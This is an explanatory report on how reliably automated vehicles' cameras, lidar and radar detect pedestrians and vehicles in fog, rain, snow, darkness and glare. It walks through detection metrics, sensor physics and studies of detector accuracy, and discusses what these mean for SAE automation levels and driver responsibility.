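# How reliably automated vehicles perceive road hazards, and what their errors mean for who should drive

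## What an automated vehicle must perceive and who is responsible for driving

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the steering, braking and watching that a human driver would otherwise do. The computer uses data from cameras, which record images; radar, which measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves; and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software must work out from these data where the road runs, what is on it, what the people and vehicles there will do next, and how much grip the tyres have. Some systems only assist a driver, who has to keep watching the road. Others do all the driving on certain roads and in certain weather, and a few carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. All of them make mistakes about the road, and who is supposed to catch those mistakes depends on the system.

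### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet evening, 40 metres from a crossing, as a pedestrian walks towards the kerb. It covers about 14 metres a second and will reach the crossing in just under three seconds. All figures for this scene, here and later, are illustrative.

The camera records images, the lidar produces a cloud of distance points, and the radar picks up echoes. A neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled examples, then draws a box around each object it finds in the camera image and gives the box a class (such as "person" or "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) use four classes (car, bus, truck and person). They regard camera detection as essential even in vehicles that also have lidar and radar, because the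 vehicle relies on it to recognise road users and interpret the scene.

A box in one image does not show movement, so a tracking program links the pedestrian's boxes from successive images into a track with a speed and a direction. At ten images a second and an ordinary walking pace, she moves about 14 centimetres from one image to the next. Prediction then extends the track into the future. If she is 1.5 metres from the kerb, she will reach it in about a second, well before the car does, and the program must estimate the probability that she will step out. Planning uses that probability and an estimate of how slippery the road is to choose a speed and a path. Control turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

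A mistake early in this chain causes errors in later stages, even if those stages work flawlessly. If the detector draws no box around the pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to follow and the planner keeps the vehicle at 50 km/h. A misplaced box has a subtler effect because the tracker computes speed from changes in position. If the box jumps around, a person who is standing still can appear to be moving quickly.

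A second computation must run alongside the chain to determine whether the system should be driving at all. The system can output no boxes either because a crossing is empty or because glare hides it. To tell these cases apart, the vehicle needs a separate check on whether its sensors can still see well enough (degradation detection) and a way to judge the weather, light and road.

### Hazard and risk

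The pedestrian and the wet asphalt are hazards, things that can lead to harm. Risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose a car passing this crossing at 50 km/h has one chance in 100,000 of hitting somebody, and one such collision in ten is fatal. The risk of a death is then one in a million per passage. At 30 km/h the car needs less road to stop and hits less hard, so both the probability and the severity fall, say to one in 400,000 and one in 50. The risk drops to one in 20 million, although the hazards are the same. Detecting every hazard is therefore not enough, because the system must also choose the right speed.

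Safety engineers use "hazard" more narrowly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines it as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's own behaviour, such as continuing at full speed towards an occupied crossing. The pedestrian is part of the scenario in which that behaviour can hurt someone, rather than the hazard itself. The rest of this report uses the word in its everyday sense.

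### Who has to notice

SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aircraft industries, publishes the usual vocabulary for dividing driving between human and machine. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation. The level depends on who does which parts of the driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. For perception, the important difference between the levels is who has to notice when it fails.

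At Level 2, the human is responsible for driving. The system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise only some of what happens on a road, so the driver has to watch for the rest and step in without waiting for an alarm. The driver also judges whether the conditions suit the system. The same is true at Level 1, where the system handles steering or speed but not both. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it intervenes for a moment and does not drive. "Driver assistance" here means everything up to and including Level 2.

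From Level 3 upwards, the system is called an "automated driving system". While engaged, it does the whole driving task and monitors its own performance. At Level 3, the human need not supervise but must stay ready for a takeover, the transfer of driving back to a person. The system requests a takeover with a warning, which SAE International calls a request to intervene and UN regulations call a transition demand, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. SAE compares this readiness to being able to notice a telephone ringing without having watched it.

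A Level 4 system must detect problems and respond to them without human help. If it cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the vehicle stopped somewhere reasonably safe. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and summons help. Passengers do not need to intervene or even be awake. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example of Level 4, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, uses them to explain why Level 5 is so hard to reach. A Level 5 system would drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human can, and would have to pull over only in conditions that human drivers could not handle either, such as a white-out snowstorm.

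A system's rating at any level from 1 to 4 applies only within its operating conditions, the roads, weather, light and speeds for which its makers designed it (the standards call these the operational design domain, or ODD). A Level 3 or 4 system must itself refuse to start outside these conditions and detect when it is about to leave them. Weather makes this harder because it can change within minutes. Under J3016, a system that needs visible lane lines may continue through a short stretch where they have faded by using a digital map or following the car in front, and it asks for a takeover only if the lines stay faded for longer.

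The conditions in which a system operates matter as much as its level. A Level 4 shuttle on a fenced-off track can have a far easier driving task than a Level 3 car on open roads in the rain. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the Level 3 systems that reached customers cost €6,000 to €7,000, switched off often, and worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h until a recent increase. BMW is discontinuing its system in this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do much the same. Liability is part of the reason, since from Level 3 upwards the manufacturer is liable while the system drives.

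An SAE level defines who is supposed to notice a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and no test can measure it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the person meant to take over. A worse problem is that a Level 3 system requests a takeover only when it detects a fault or the edge of its operating conditions. If it misses a pedestrian while every sensor is working and its self-check finds no fault, it makes no request. SAE expects the user to react unprompted only to evident failures, such as a burst tyre, and a missed pedestrian is not evident to someone reading e-mail.

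At Level 2 the weak point is the driver. Neumeister and Pape (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, tested Level 2 cars in rain, snow, ice and sun glare for the US Department of Transportation and found that performance varied considerably between cars. Workshops with government, industry and academics also revealed that it was unclear who should decide whether the current and forecast weather was within a car's operating conditions. J3016 now makes the driver responsible for this at Level 2, but drivers may not know it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla, concerns nine crashes involving Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system. NHTSA thinks the circumstances suggest that the drivers may have been unaware that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.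 The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect when poor visibility has impaired it and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July 2026, but it is treating a system's ability to check itself as a safety matter even at Level 2, where J3016 makes the driver responsible for noticing such problems.

### Counting what a detector misses

Suppose ten pedestrians appear in a set of test images, and a detector draws ten boxes labelled "person". Eight boxes are on real pedestrians, and the other two are false alarms, one on a litter bin and one on a reflection in a puddle. *Precision* is the share of boxes that are right, 8 out of 10, or 0.8. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the detector found, also 8 out of 10. The *miss rate* is one minus recall, or 0.2, because the detector missed two of the ten pedestrians. Precision and recall happen to be equal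 in this example. If the detector had drawn six more boxes on lamp posts, precision would have fallen to 0.5 and recall would have stayed at 0.8.

The usual test of whether a detector has found a pedestrian divides the area its box shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, and requires a result of at least 0.5. For example, a true box might be 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detected box the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the ratio is 0.6 and the detection counts. If the error is 15 pixels, the ratio is 2,500 to 5,500, or about 0.45, and the detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though a car might well have braked for it.

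The confidence threshold matters more. A vehicle acts on boxes that score above it and discards the others. Suppose the ten boxes, in order of confidence, scored 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.33, and that the two false alarms are the ones at 0.62 and 0.41. Then the same detector, on the same images, gives these results:

| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
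|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 10 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 40% |

(Whether a score of 0.8 really means that the detector is right 80% of the time is a further matter, called calibration.)

Researchers average over all thresholds when they compare detectors, so that the result does not depend on any single one. They go down the list of boxes, note the precision each time a box correctly finds another pedestrian, and divide the sum of these precisions by the number of real pedestrians. Here the precision is 1 at each of the first six correct boxes, 7/8 at the seventh and 8/10 at the eighth. The two pedestrians the detector missed add nothing. The sum is 7.675, and dividing it by ten gives an average precision of about 0.77. The mean of this figure over all object classes is called *mAP50*, where the 50 refers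 to the 0.5 overlap.

So the score of 0.77 applies to all three rows of the table. It is useful for ranking detectors, but it does not measure how many people a deployed system misses, because that depends on the threshold the manufacturer has chosen. The score also gives each class equal weight, regardless of how many objects the class contains. The fog images of Mahin and colleagues contain 238 people and 23 buses, but each class contributes a quarter of the score, so one bus counts about as much as ten people. Mahin and colleagues also report precision and recall, and recall for the class "person" is the relevant measure for missed pedestrians.

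Even that number applies to single images, while a car approaching a crossing takes dozens. Misses in successive images are not independent, because the dark coat and glare that hide a pedestrian in one image are still there in the next. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 20% of images, five misses in a row would therefore be more likely than the roughly three in 10,000 expected from independent misses.

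### Harm without a broken part

Car makers have long guarded against faults such as a dead sensor or a software bug, which the ISO 26262 family of standards covers. But a car can also miss a pedestrian and drive at her when its camera works and its software runs as written. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers this kind of failure. It applies to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and to emergency intervention systems, and ISO now lists it as due for revision.

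The central term is "functional insufficiency", which means either a gap in the specification, such as no requirement to recognise a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, or a detector that isn't good enough to meet a requirement that was specified. ISO lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor input or environmental conditions among the causes of dangerous behaviour in a fault-free system, and considers these especially relevant to machine learning. SAE International makes a matching distinction in J3016, where it does not class a Level 2 system's passing lapse as a system failure if the lapse results from the limits of the system's design.

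An insufficiency can remain in a vehicle for years without effect until what ISO calls a triggering condition activates it. On the wet evening, the insufficiency is that the detector gives low scores to dark figures against bright reflections, and the trigger is a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a puddle reflecting headlights. The detector's output is then wrong, the car fails to slow down, and harm results if she steps out and nobody brakes in time. Replacing parts would not help. The manufacturer can improve the detector, restrict the operating conditions so that the trigger no longer arises, or hand the driving to a human, but it must first find the trigger. It must also decide how much residual risk is acceptable. ISO's example criterion is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, but ISO does not specify X.

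Handing over to a human introduces a second set of insufficiencies. ISO analyses a Level 2 motorway system with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. For harm to occur, one triggering condition has to make the car steer a wrong path, the driver has to be inattentive, and another triggering condition has to keep the camera from detecting the inattention. Multiplying the three probabilities would understate the risk if these events are linked. Low sun, for example, could plausibly supply both triggering conditions at once by dazzling the road camera and casting hard shadows across the driver's face.

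## How fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare degrade cameras, lidar and radar

A detector can find a pedestrian only if enough light or radio energy travels from her to a sensor. Fog, rain and snow absorb or deflect some of that energy, and they also scatter other light or radio waves into the sensor. Both effects vary with wavelength. Cameras record visible light, which has a wavelength of around half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Car lidars typically use infrared pulses of about 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, and car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long.

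### Cameras in fog

Fog consists of water droplets roughly 1 to 40 micrometres across. They scatter an object's light out of the path to the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Koschmieder's model describes both effects for each pixel x of an image:

I(x) = J(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

Here I is the brightness the camera records, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air. A, the atmospheric light, is the glow of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through, and d is the object's distance in metres. The extinction coefficient β, measured per metre, describes how dense the fog is, and a larger β means the light fades faster.

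Meteorologists usually describe fog by its visibility, the distance at which t has fallen to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is about 3/β. Fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 km, which corresponds to a β of 0.003 (Mohamed and Huang, 2026, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*). A visibility of 50 m corresponds to a β of 0.06.

The transmission, t, is also the share of contrast that survives. Fog adds the same glow to two neighbouring points at the same distance, such as one on a pedestrian's coat and one on the wall behind her, so the difference in their recorded brightness is (J₁ − J₂)·t. With a visibility of 50 m, t is exp(−1.8), or 17%, at 30 m, and 5% at 50 m. If the coat has a brightness of 0.1, the wall 0.5 and the fog 0.8, on a scale from black (0) to white (1), the camera records about 0.68 for the coat and 0.75 for the wall at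 30 m. In an image with 256 brightness levels, the difference shrinks from 102 levels in clear air to 17 at 30 m and 5 at 50 m.

Software can try to reverse the equation, a process called "dehazing", by subtracting the glow and dividing by t. But this also divides the camera's noise by t, which at 50 m makes it 20 times larger. This is one reason dehazing helps less than you would expect from the restored pictures. In simulated fog, the best dehazing program in *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) recovered only a third to a half of the detection accuracy lost to the fog. Colour doesn't help much either. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog and found that the fog's red, green and blue values were nearly equal, so a red jacket fades towards the same grey as everything else.

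The formula with a single β assumes the fog is uniform, but real fog is often patchy. A bank 10 m thick with a β of 0.2 lets through exp(−2), or 14%, of the light from anything behind it, even if the air on both sides is clear. A driver or roadside instrument a short distance away may not detect the bank.

### Darkness, glare and a dirty lens

At night a camera receives too few photons for a clean image. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average fluctuates by about √N from one image to the next. With 10,000 photons, the fluctuation is 1% of the signal. With 100 it is 10%, so a single pixel can't reliably distinguish a coat from the hedge behind it if the coat reflects only 5% less light. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects; a car at 50 km/h covers almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*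 (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that a detector missed 28% to 36% of objects in night images when its confidence threshold had been set on clear-day images.

Glare gives a camera too much light. Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full, the camera records white regardless of what else lies in that direction. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and brightens the rest of the picture, which lowers contrast much as the fog's glow does. A shorter exposure recovers detail in the bright areas but loses it in the shadows, where a pedestrian in a dark coat is likely to be. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) points out that sunlight may further degrade a camera's view in fog, because the droplets scatter it along the whole path to the target.

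A raindrop on the camera's cover acts as an extra lens and blurs part of the image for as long as it stays there, which may be well after the rain has stopped. Dirt and frost block the light. Smith and colleagues list heating elements, water-repellent coatings and small wipers as remedies, although these may wear the surface over time. Koschmieder's model covers none of these effects, which can blind a camera even in clear air with a visibility of several kilometres.

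### Lidar and the return journey

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. Fog does, because the pulse has to cross the fog on the way to the pedestrian and again on the way back. The surviving share is exp(−βd) multiplied by itself, or exp(−2βd). For a visibility of 50 m, the two formulas give:

| Distance | Contrast left in the camera image | Laser light left after the round trip |
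|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 30 m | 17% | 2.7% |
| 40 m | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The two columns don't translate directly into detection ranges. A camera has to pick out a small difference in a bright picture, while a lidar only needs a pulse that stands out from the background, and a sensitive receiver can detect a very weak one. But lidar returns weaken with distance even in clear air, and fog weakens them further. In the simulation by Panwar and colleagues, a lidar with a nominal range of 120 m received essentially no returns from beyond 36 m when visibility was 50 m.

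The droplets also reflect part of the pulse straight back (backscatter). This reflection is strongest close to the car, where the pulse has lost little energy, and it can be stronger than the echo from a real object further on. The lidar then reports a point where there is only fog. Worse, it may drop the real object, because a typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest peaks in the light returning from each direction and discards the rest before any object detector can use them.

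Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar in an outdoor car park, used a fog machine to blow fog between them, and recorded the full returning signal instead of just the peaks. They already knew from fog-free recordings where each vehicle's surface was, so they could check whether its echo was among the strongest peaks. They graded the fog by how much of the echo's strength remained:

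| Echo strength left | Rays with the object among the three strongest peaks | Rays with the object as the strongest peak |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 70% | 65.8% | 26.4% |
| Below 40% | 34.9% | 11.6% |

In the mildest fog, with at least 70% of the echo left, the object was among the three strongest peaks in 87.1% of rays. In the thickest fog, a lidar that reports one point per ray would have lost nearly nine-tenths of the points on a vehicle less than 20 m away. The rear of a car 15 m away would still have several hundred points, because it fills nearly 8,000 of this sensor's closely spaced rays. A pedestrian at 60 m fills only about 150 rays and would keep only a few points, if any. The artificial fog was deliberately patchy, so it could hide one part of a vehicle and leave another almost intact. Ikeda and colleagues conclude that lidars should output the full signal, but they have not yet published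 results on how many more objects a detector would find that way.

In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) drove a car with two roof-mounted lidars through heavy artificial fog on a test track. He estimated the fog's extinction coefficient, β, from how quickly its unwanted reflections faded within the first 3 m in front of the lidar. β was 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, from which Lee calculates a detection range of 17 to 19 m. This range is somewhat high, because the constant he uses (3.912) corresponds to a contrast of 2%, not the 5% he states. With a 5% contrast, the visibility was about 14 m. Visibility also describes how far a person can see, which may differ from a lidar's range. But after Lee added a regression fitted to his test drives, the estimate was within 2 m, on average over six runs, of the distance at which the lidar first detected the object.

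Raindrops and snowflakes also produce false points. They are much larger and fewer than fog droplets, so the points are scattered and last for a single scan, whereas fog produces a continuous veil. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* ranks these false points as the most severe effect of bad weather on lidar, ahead of lost range and weaker returns. Returns weaken partly because rain and snow change how well surfaces reflect, so a detector trained on dry roads and dry coats receives different values from wet ones. Low sun also interferes with lidar, because sunlight contains the same infrared wavelengths as the pulse and raises the background against which the receiver must detect it.

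### Radar

Radar with a wavelength of 4 millimetres works in fog that a camera cannot see through, because its waves are at least a hundred times longer than a fog droplet is wide. A droplet that small hardly disturbs the radar wave, but it strongly scatters light, whose wavelength is close to the droplet's size or smaller. Radar also needs no daylight, and it measures an object's speed directly from the change in frequency of the echo.

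Rain degrades radar more than fog does because raindrops are a few millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) cites 1988 measurements by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, in which rain affected radar more than any other weather, by weakening the signal and producing echoes. Still, *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, describes radar as robust in rain and snow, which severely degrade cameras and lidar.

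Radar's long wavelength makes its picture coarse. The smallest angle that an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a 4-millimetre wave and an antenna 10 cm wide, that is 0.04 radians, or a little over 2 degrees, which spans 1.6 m at a distance of 40 m. The lidar in the car-park test fires its rays 0.1 degrees apart, or 7 cm at the same distance. A pedestrian next to a parked van can therefore merge with it into one radar echo, unless she is moving and the radar can distinguish her by her speed. Most available radars distinguish directions only horizontally, according to a guide to sensor terms from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, so they cannot use the direction of an echo to distinguish a stopped lorry from a bridge above the road. Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, horizontal direction and speed.

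People also reflect radio waves weakly. An echo's strength is proportional to the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much it reflects, and falls with the fourth power of distance. If a pedestrian has a tenth of a car's cross-section, the radar loses her at 56% of the distance at which it loses the car (the fourth root of 0.1 is 0.56). Guard rails, drain covers and echoes that bounce off several surfaces add clutter that makes a weak echo easy to miss. *RADE-Net* (2026), which tested a radar-only detector, reports low detection scores for pedestrians and bicycles. It attributes the low scores mainly to the small cross-sections of pedestrians and bicycles, to false echoes from larger objects that cover them, and to how few of them are in the data.

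*RADE-Net* also reports that radar models scored notably better in bad weather than in normal weather. It attributes the difference to the data, in which the distances to labelled objects were distributed differently in different weather. Similar differences could skew any comparison of weather conditions that uses data from different roads and days.

### Measurements in natural weather

Fog machines and simulators make weather repeatable, but they leave out much of what happens on a road. Smith and colleagues, from the National Physical Laboratory and the UK's weather service, the Met Office, therefore ran radars, lidars and cameras outdoors from January 2022 to March 2024, aimed at fixed targets up to 250 m away. Visibility at the site fell below 1 km for a total of 206 hours over 102 days. The team measured the weather at several points and, separately, how much light and microwave energy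 the air absorbed or scattered, so that they could distinguish losses in the air from losses caused by a wet sensor window or target.

The published analysis covers three case-study days, one neutral, one with rain and one with fog. In several cases the sensors' losses followed the rain rate or the visibility. But the uncertainties were large, and wet sensor windows and wet targets also affected the results, so Smith and colleagues consider it problematic to say how severe the weather must be before a sensor stops being trustworthy. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to set an operating limit such as "no driving when visibility is below 100 m", because sensors can have a good or a poor view at the same visibility, depending on how wet they are.

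### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion combines the data from several sensors into one description of the road. In late fusion, a separate program lists the objects in each sensor's data, and another program matches the lists. Other systems combine the data earlier. One of the detectors used by Panwar and colleagues places camera and lidar data on a shared overhead map of the road, and a neural network learns how to combine them.

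A camera and a radar can together give strong evidence that a person is present when neither does alone. Suppose the odds that somebody is standing at the kerb 40 m ahead are 1 to 10 before any sensor reports. The camera's software then reports a person there, which it does 20 times as often when somebody is there as when nobody is, so the odds rise to 20 to 10, or 2 to 1. The radar also picks up an echo from the same spot. Such an echo is five times as common when a person is there, so the odds rise to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. The probability would have been 67% with the camera alone and 33% with the radar alone.

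If a lidar also returns no points from the kerb, the odds change. In clear air it almost never misses a person at 40 m, so an absence of points might be 100 times as likely when the kerb is empty as when someone is there. Multiplying by 1/100 lowers the odds of a pedestrian from 10 to 1 to 1 to 10, and the car drives on. In fog with 50 m visibility, however, less than 1% of the pulse survives the round trip to 40 m, so the lidar is likely to return no points whether or not anybody is there. The right factor is then close to 1, and the odds should stay near 10 to 1. Fusion fails here because the software treats "no data" as "no pedestrian". Smith and colleagues similarly warn that if heavy rain cuts a camera's range from 100 m to 20 m, the vehicle must not conclude that the road beyond 20 m is empty.

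False alarms can also have high confidence scores. For example, camera software might label a reflection as a person with a score of 0.95. That detection can outweigh a radar and a lidar that both show nothing if the software that combines the sensor data gives the camera enough weight.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the sensors err independently. Fog weakens both cameras and lidar, so lidar adds less protection in fog than at night, when only the camera is impaired. Radar is more useful in fog, but it doesn't make up for what the other sensors lose. In *ATN3D* (2026), two detectors that combine lidar and radar still scored 26% and 28% lower at long range than at short range in heavy fog, with the sharpest drop for small objects. A network that learns its own weights can also make the clear-weather mistake if its training data included little fog.

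### The case for cameras alone, and the case against

Tesla stopped using radar for its driver-assistance system in 2021 and switched it off in cars that already had it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons given by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. He said that once the cameras and their software were good enough, radar began to lower the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that because people drive with eyes and brains, cars should be able to drive with cameras and artificial neural networks.

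In principle, adding radar should never make perception worse, because a sensor that carries no information has a factor of 1 in the odds calculation and changes nothing. An extra sensor does harm only when the software gives it the wrong weight, but that is hard to avoid with a radar that can't measure height. Such a radar can't tell a bridge over the road from a stopped lorry, so a car that trusts every stationary echo brakes for bridges, while one that ignores them all gets no help from radar when a lorry has stopped in fog. Musk's complaint is therefore plausible for the radars Tesla removed, but weaker for 4D radars, which can tell the two apart.

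People drive by sight, which suggests that cameras could be enough for automated vehicles where people see well. The argument is weaker in fog, where people see badly. Fog contributes to about 40,000 crashes a year in the United States, according to Ikeda and colleagues. A careful driver slows down in fog, and a camera-only car would have to do the same.

The opposing argument is that different types of sensor fail independently. USDOT (2026), the US transport department, advises developers to combine sensors whose strengths offset one another's weaknesses, because no single type offers precise geometry, an understanding of the scene and resistance to weather. Jalopnik asks why a car should be limited to human senses when better ones exist, and quotes NHTSA on the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar works best in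 such cases because a car is a large metal reflector. However, the measurements in fog contradict Jalopnik's further claim that low visibility has little effect on lidar.

Recent tests partly support the argument for radar. In *RADE-Net*, radar-only and camera-radar models lost less performance in bad weather than lidar, which dropped drastically. But the paper's own radar-only model outscored the camera-radar models in all weather conditions, so adding a camera did not guarantee a better result, although the networks also differed, which makes it hard to say how much the sensors themselves contributed. Panwar and colleagues added radar to a camera-lidar detector and found that its detection score rose by about 0.01 at every fog density, with the smallest gain in the densest fog. Their simulation left the radar unaffected by fog, so weather can't explain the modest gain, although the radar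 faced only forwards and did not record how strongly each object reflected its signal.

Neither test used Tesla's cameras or software, and the simulated one contained no pedestrians. The physics clearly supports adding radar to detect a stopped car in fog. The benefit is less clear for a pedestrian at the kerb, because her weak radar echo may be lost beside that of a parked van just when the camera and lidar can no longer detect her. Even a car with all three sensors may therefore have to drive very slowly.

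## How accurately detectors find road users in bad weather and at night

An image that has lost contrast may still contain enough detail to reveal a pedestrian, but whether a detector finds her also depends on the images it was trained on. If those images show only sunny streets, the detector has not been trained for wet, grey or dark ones. A *domain shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Weather can cause one, as can a new country, a new camera or a different camera position.

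### Five detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin and colleagues measured how well detectors trained on clear daytime images work in bad weather and darkness. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled images from American roads, and tested them on 3,563 others from the same collection. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on 3,134 images from ACDC, a Swiss collection of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

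Three of the detectors, the small YOLOv8n and the medium-sized YOLOv8m and YOLO11m, belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all the boxes in a single pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that might contain an object, then classifies each one. DETR, a type of network called a transformer, compares every part of the image with every other part before placing its boxes.

YOLO11m scored highest in clear weather. The table gives its average precision for each class, with the number of real objects in the test images in brackets:

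| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.83 (39,711) | 0.83 (2,134) | 0.78 (7,197) | 0.84 (2,371) | 0.65 (2,000) |
| People | 0.64 (4,242) | 0.57 (238) | 0.49 (1,826) | 0.58 (778) | 0.42 (829) |
| Buses | 0.62 (754) | 0.69 (23) | 0.30 (200) | 0.26 (68) | 0.14 (57) |
| Trucks | 0.63 (2,205) | 0.66 (401) | 0.50 (553) | 0.39 (173) | 0.06 (22) |
| Mean of the four (mAP50) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

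All five detectors did worst at night, when they lost between 50% (Faster R-CNN) and 63% (DETR) of their clear-weather mAP50. They lost 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow, and at most 3% in fog. The night losses were 22% to 34% for cars, 35% to 49% for people, 77% to 88% for buses, and 73% to 91% for trucks.

YOLO11m missed 45% of the labelled people in clear weather, 53% in snow, 55% in fog, 58% in rain and 64% at night. The labels include people who are far away or partly hidden, so the detector may miss a smaller share of pedestrians who are close and in plain view, but Mahin and colleagues do not break the results down by distance. They also do not say which confidence threshold these rates belong to, or whether it was the same in all weathers. Faster R-CNN missed slightly fewer people at night (61%), but more than two-thirds of its "person" boxes were false alarms, compared with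 about a quarter of YOLO11m's.

### How much of the loss is due to the weather

The night average depends heavily on a few large vehicles. The night images contain only 22 trucks, and each of the three YOLO detectors found five. With so small a sample, the true detection rate could be from about 10% to 43%. Yet mAP50 gives those 22 trucks the same weight as the 2,000 cars. Buses and trucks together make up less than 3% of the objects in the night images, but they account for nearly three-quarters of YOLO11m's fall from 0.68 to 0.32. For cars and people alone, the average falls from 0.74 to 0.53, a loss of 27%, compared with 54% when buses and trucks are included. The loss for people is more trustworthy than the loss for trucks because it is based on 829 people.

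Mahin and colleagues also trained each detector from only one random seed. In the fog experiments described below, Mohamed and Huang trained detectors from three seeds, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 to 0.014. YOLO11m's small lead over YOLOv8m in clear weather (0.682 to 0.670) could therefore be due to chance, but the drop in scores at night is much too large to be.

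A more serious problem is that the bad-weather images came from a different country and camera than the clear-weather ones. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded the Swiss images in *ACDC* with a GoPro, mounted in front of the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow. The change seems to have made little difference for cars, since YOLO11m found them as well in Swiss fog and snow as on clear American roads. It may have affected the results for buses. In rain, average precision fell by 52% for buses but by 6% for cars in the same set of images, and it is hard to see why raindrops would hide a bus but not a car. About 60% of YOLO11m's "bus" boxes in the rain were false alarms. Some of these could be trams, which are common in Swiss cities, but Mahin and colleagues do not check this. They also list 1,661 rain images without explaining why the 2021 edition of ACDC has only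 1,000.

ACDC pairs each bad-weather image with a clear-weather photograph of the same place. Running the detectors on labelled versions of these clear-weather photographs would show how much accuracy they lose because of the Swiss locations and the GoPro camera alone. Mahin and colleagues report no such test, so the share of the detectors' lost accuracy that is due to weather is unknown.

Taylor and colleagues used BDD100K for both day and night, so the move to Switzerland doesn't affect their night results. With a threshold set to miss 20% of objects on clear days, their detector missed 28% to 36% at night, so darkness alone makes detection considerably worse. When they lowered the threshold until the detector missed only 20% at night, it produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, which would make it useless for braking.

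### Why fog barely hurt

Surprisingly, mAP50 rose from 0.68 to 0.69 in fog, even though Koschmieder's model predicts that fog reduces the contrast of everything in the image. The increase comes from the 23 buses, and without them the average drops slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69. Average precision for people fell by 10%, and YOLO11m missed 55% of them instead of 45%. Detection of cars and trucks barely changed.

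One likely reason is the density of the fog. An object 30 m away keeps 17% of its contrast if visibility is 50 m, and 74% if visibility is 300 m. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their recordings with intense fog, but fog at either visibility might look intense to someone choosing clips. Distance matters just as much, because a car 10 m away is easy to see even in thick fog.

The fog images were probably also easier because they were less crowded. They contain an average of about four cars and 0.5 people each, compared with 11 cars and 1.2 people in the clear test images, so fewer cars hide behind one another. Mohamed and Huang point out that this is a general problem with real fog data, because people stay at home in dense fog. Anyone the fog hides completely may also go unlabelled, and would then count as neither found nor missed.

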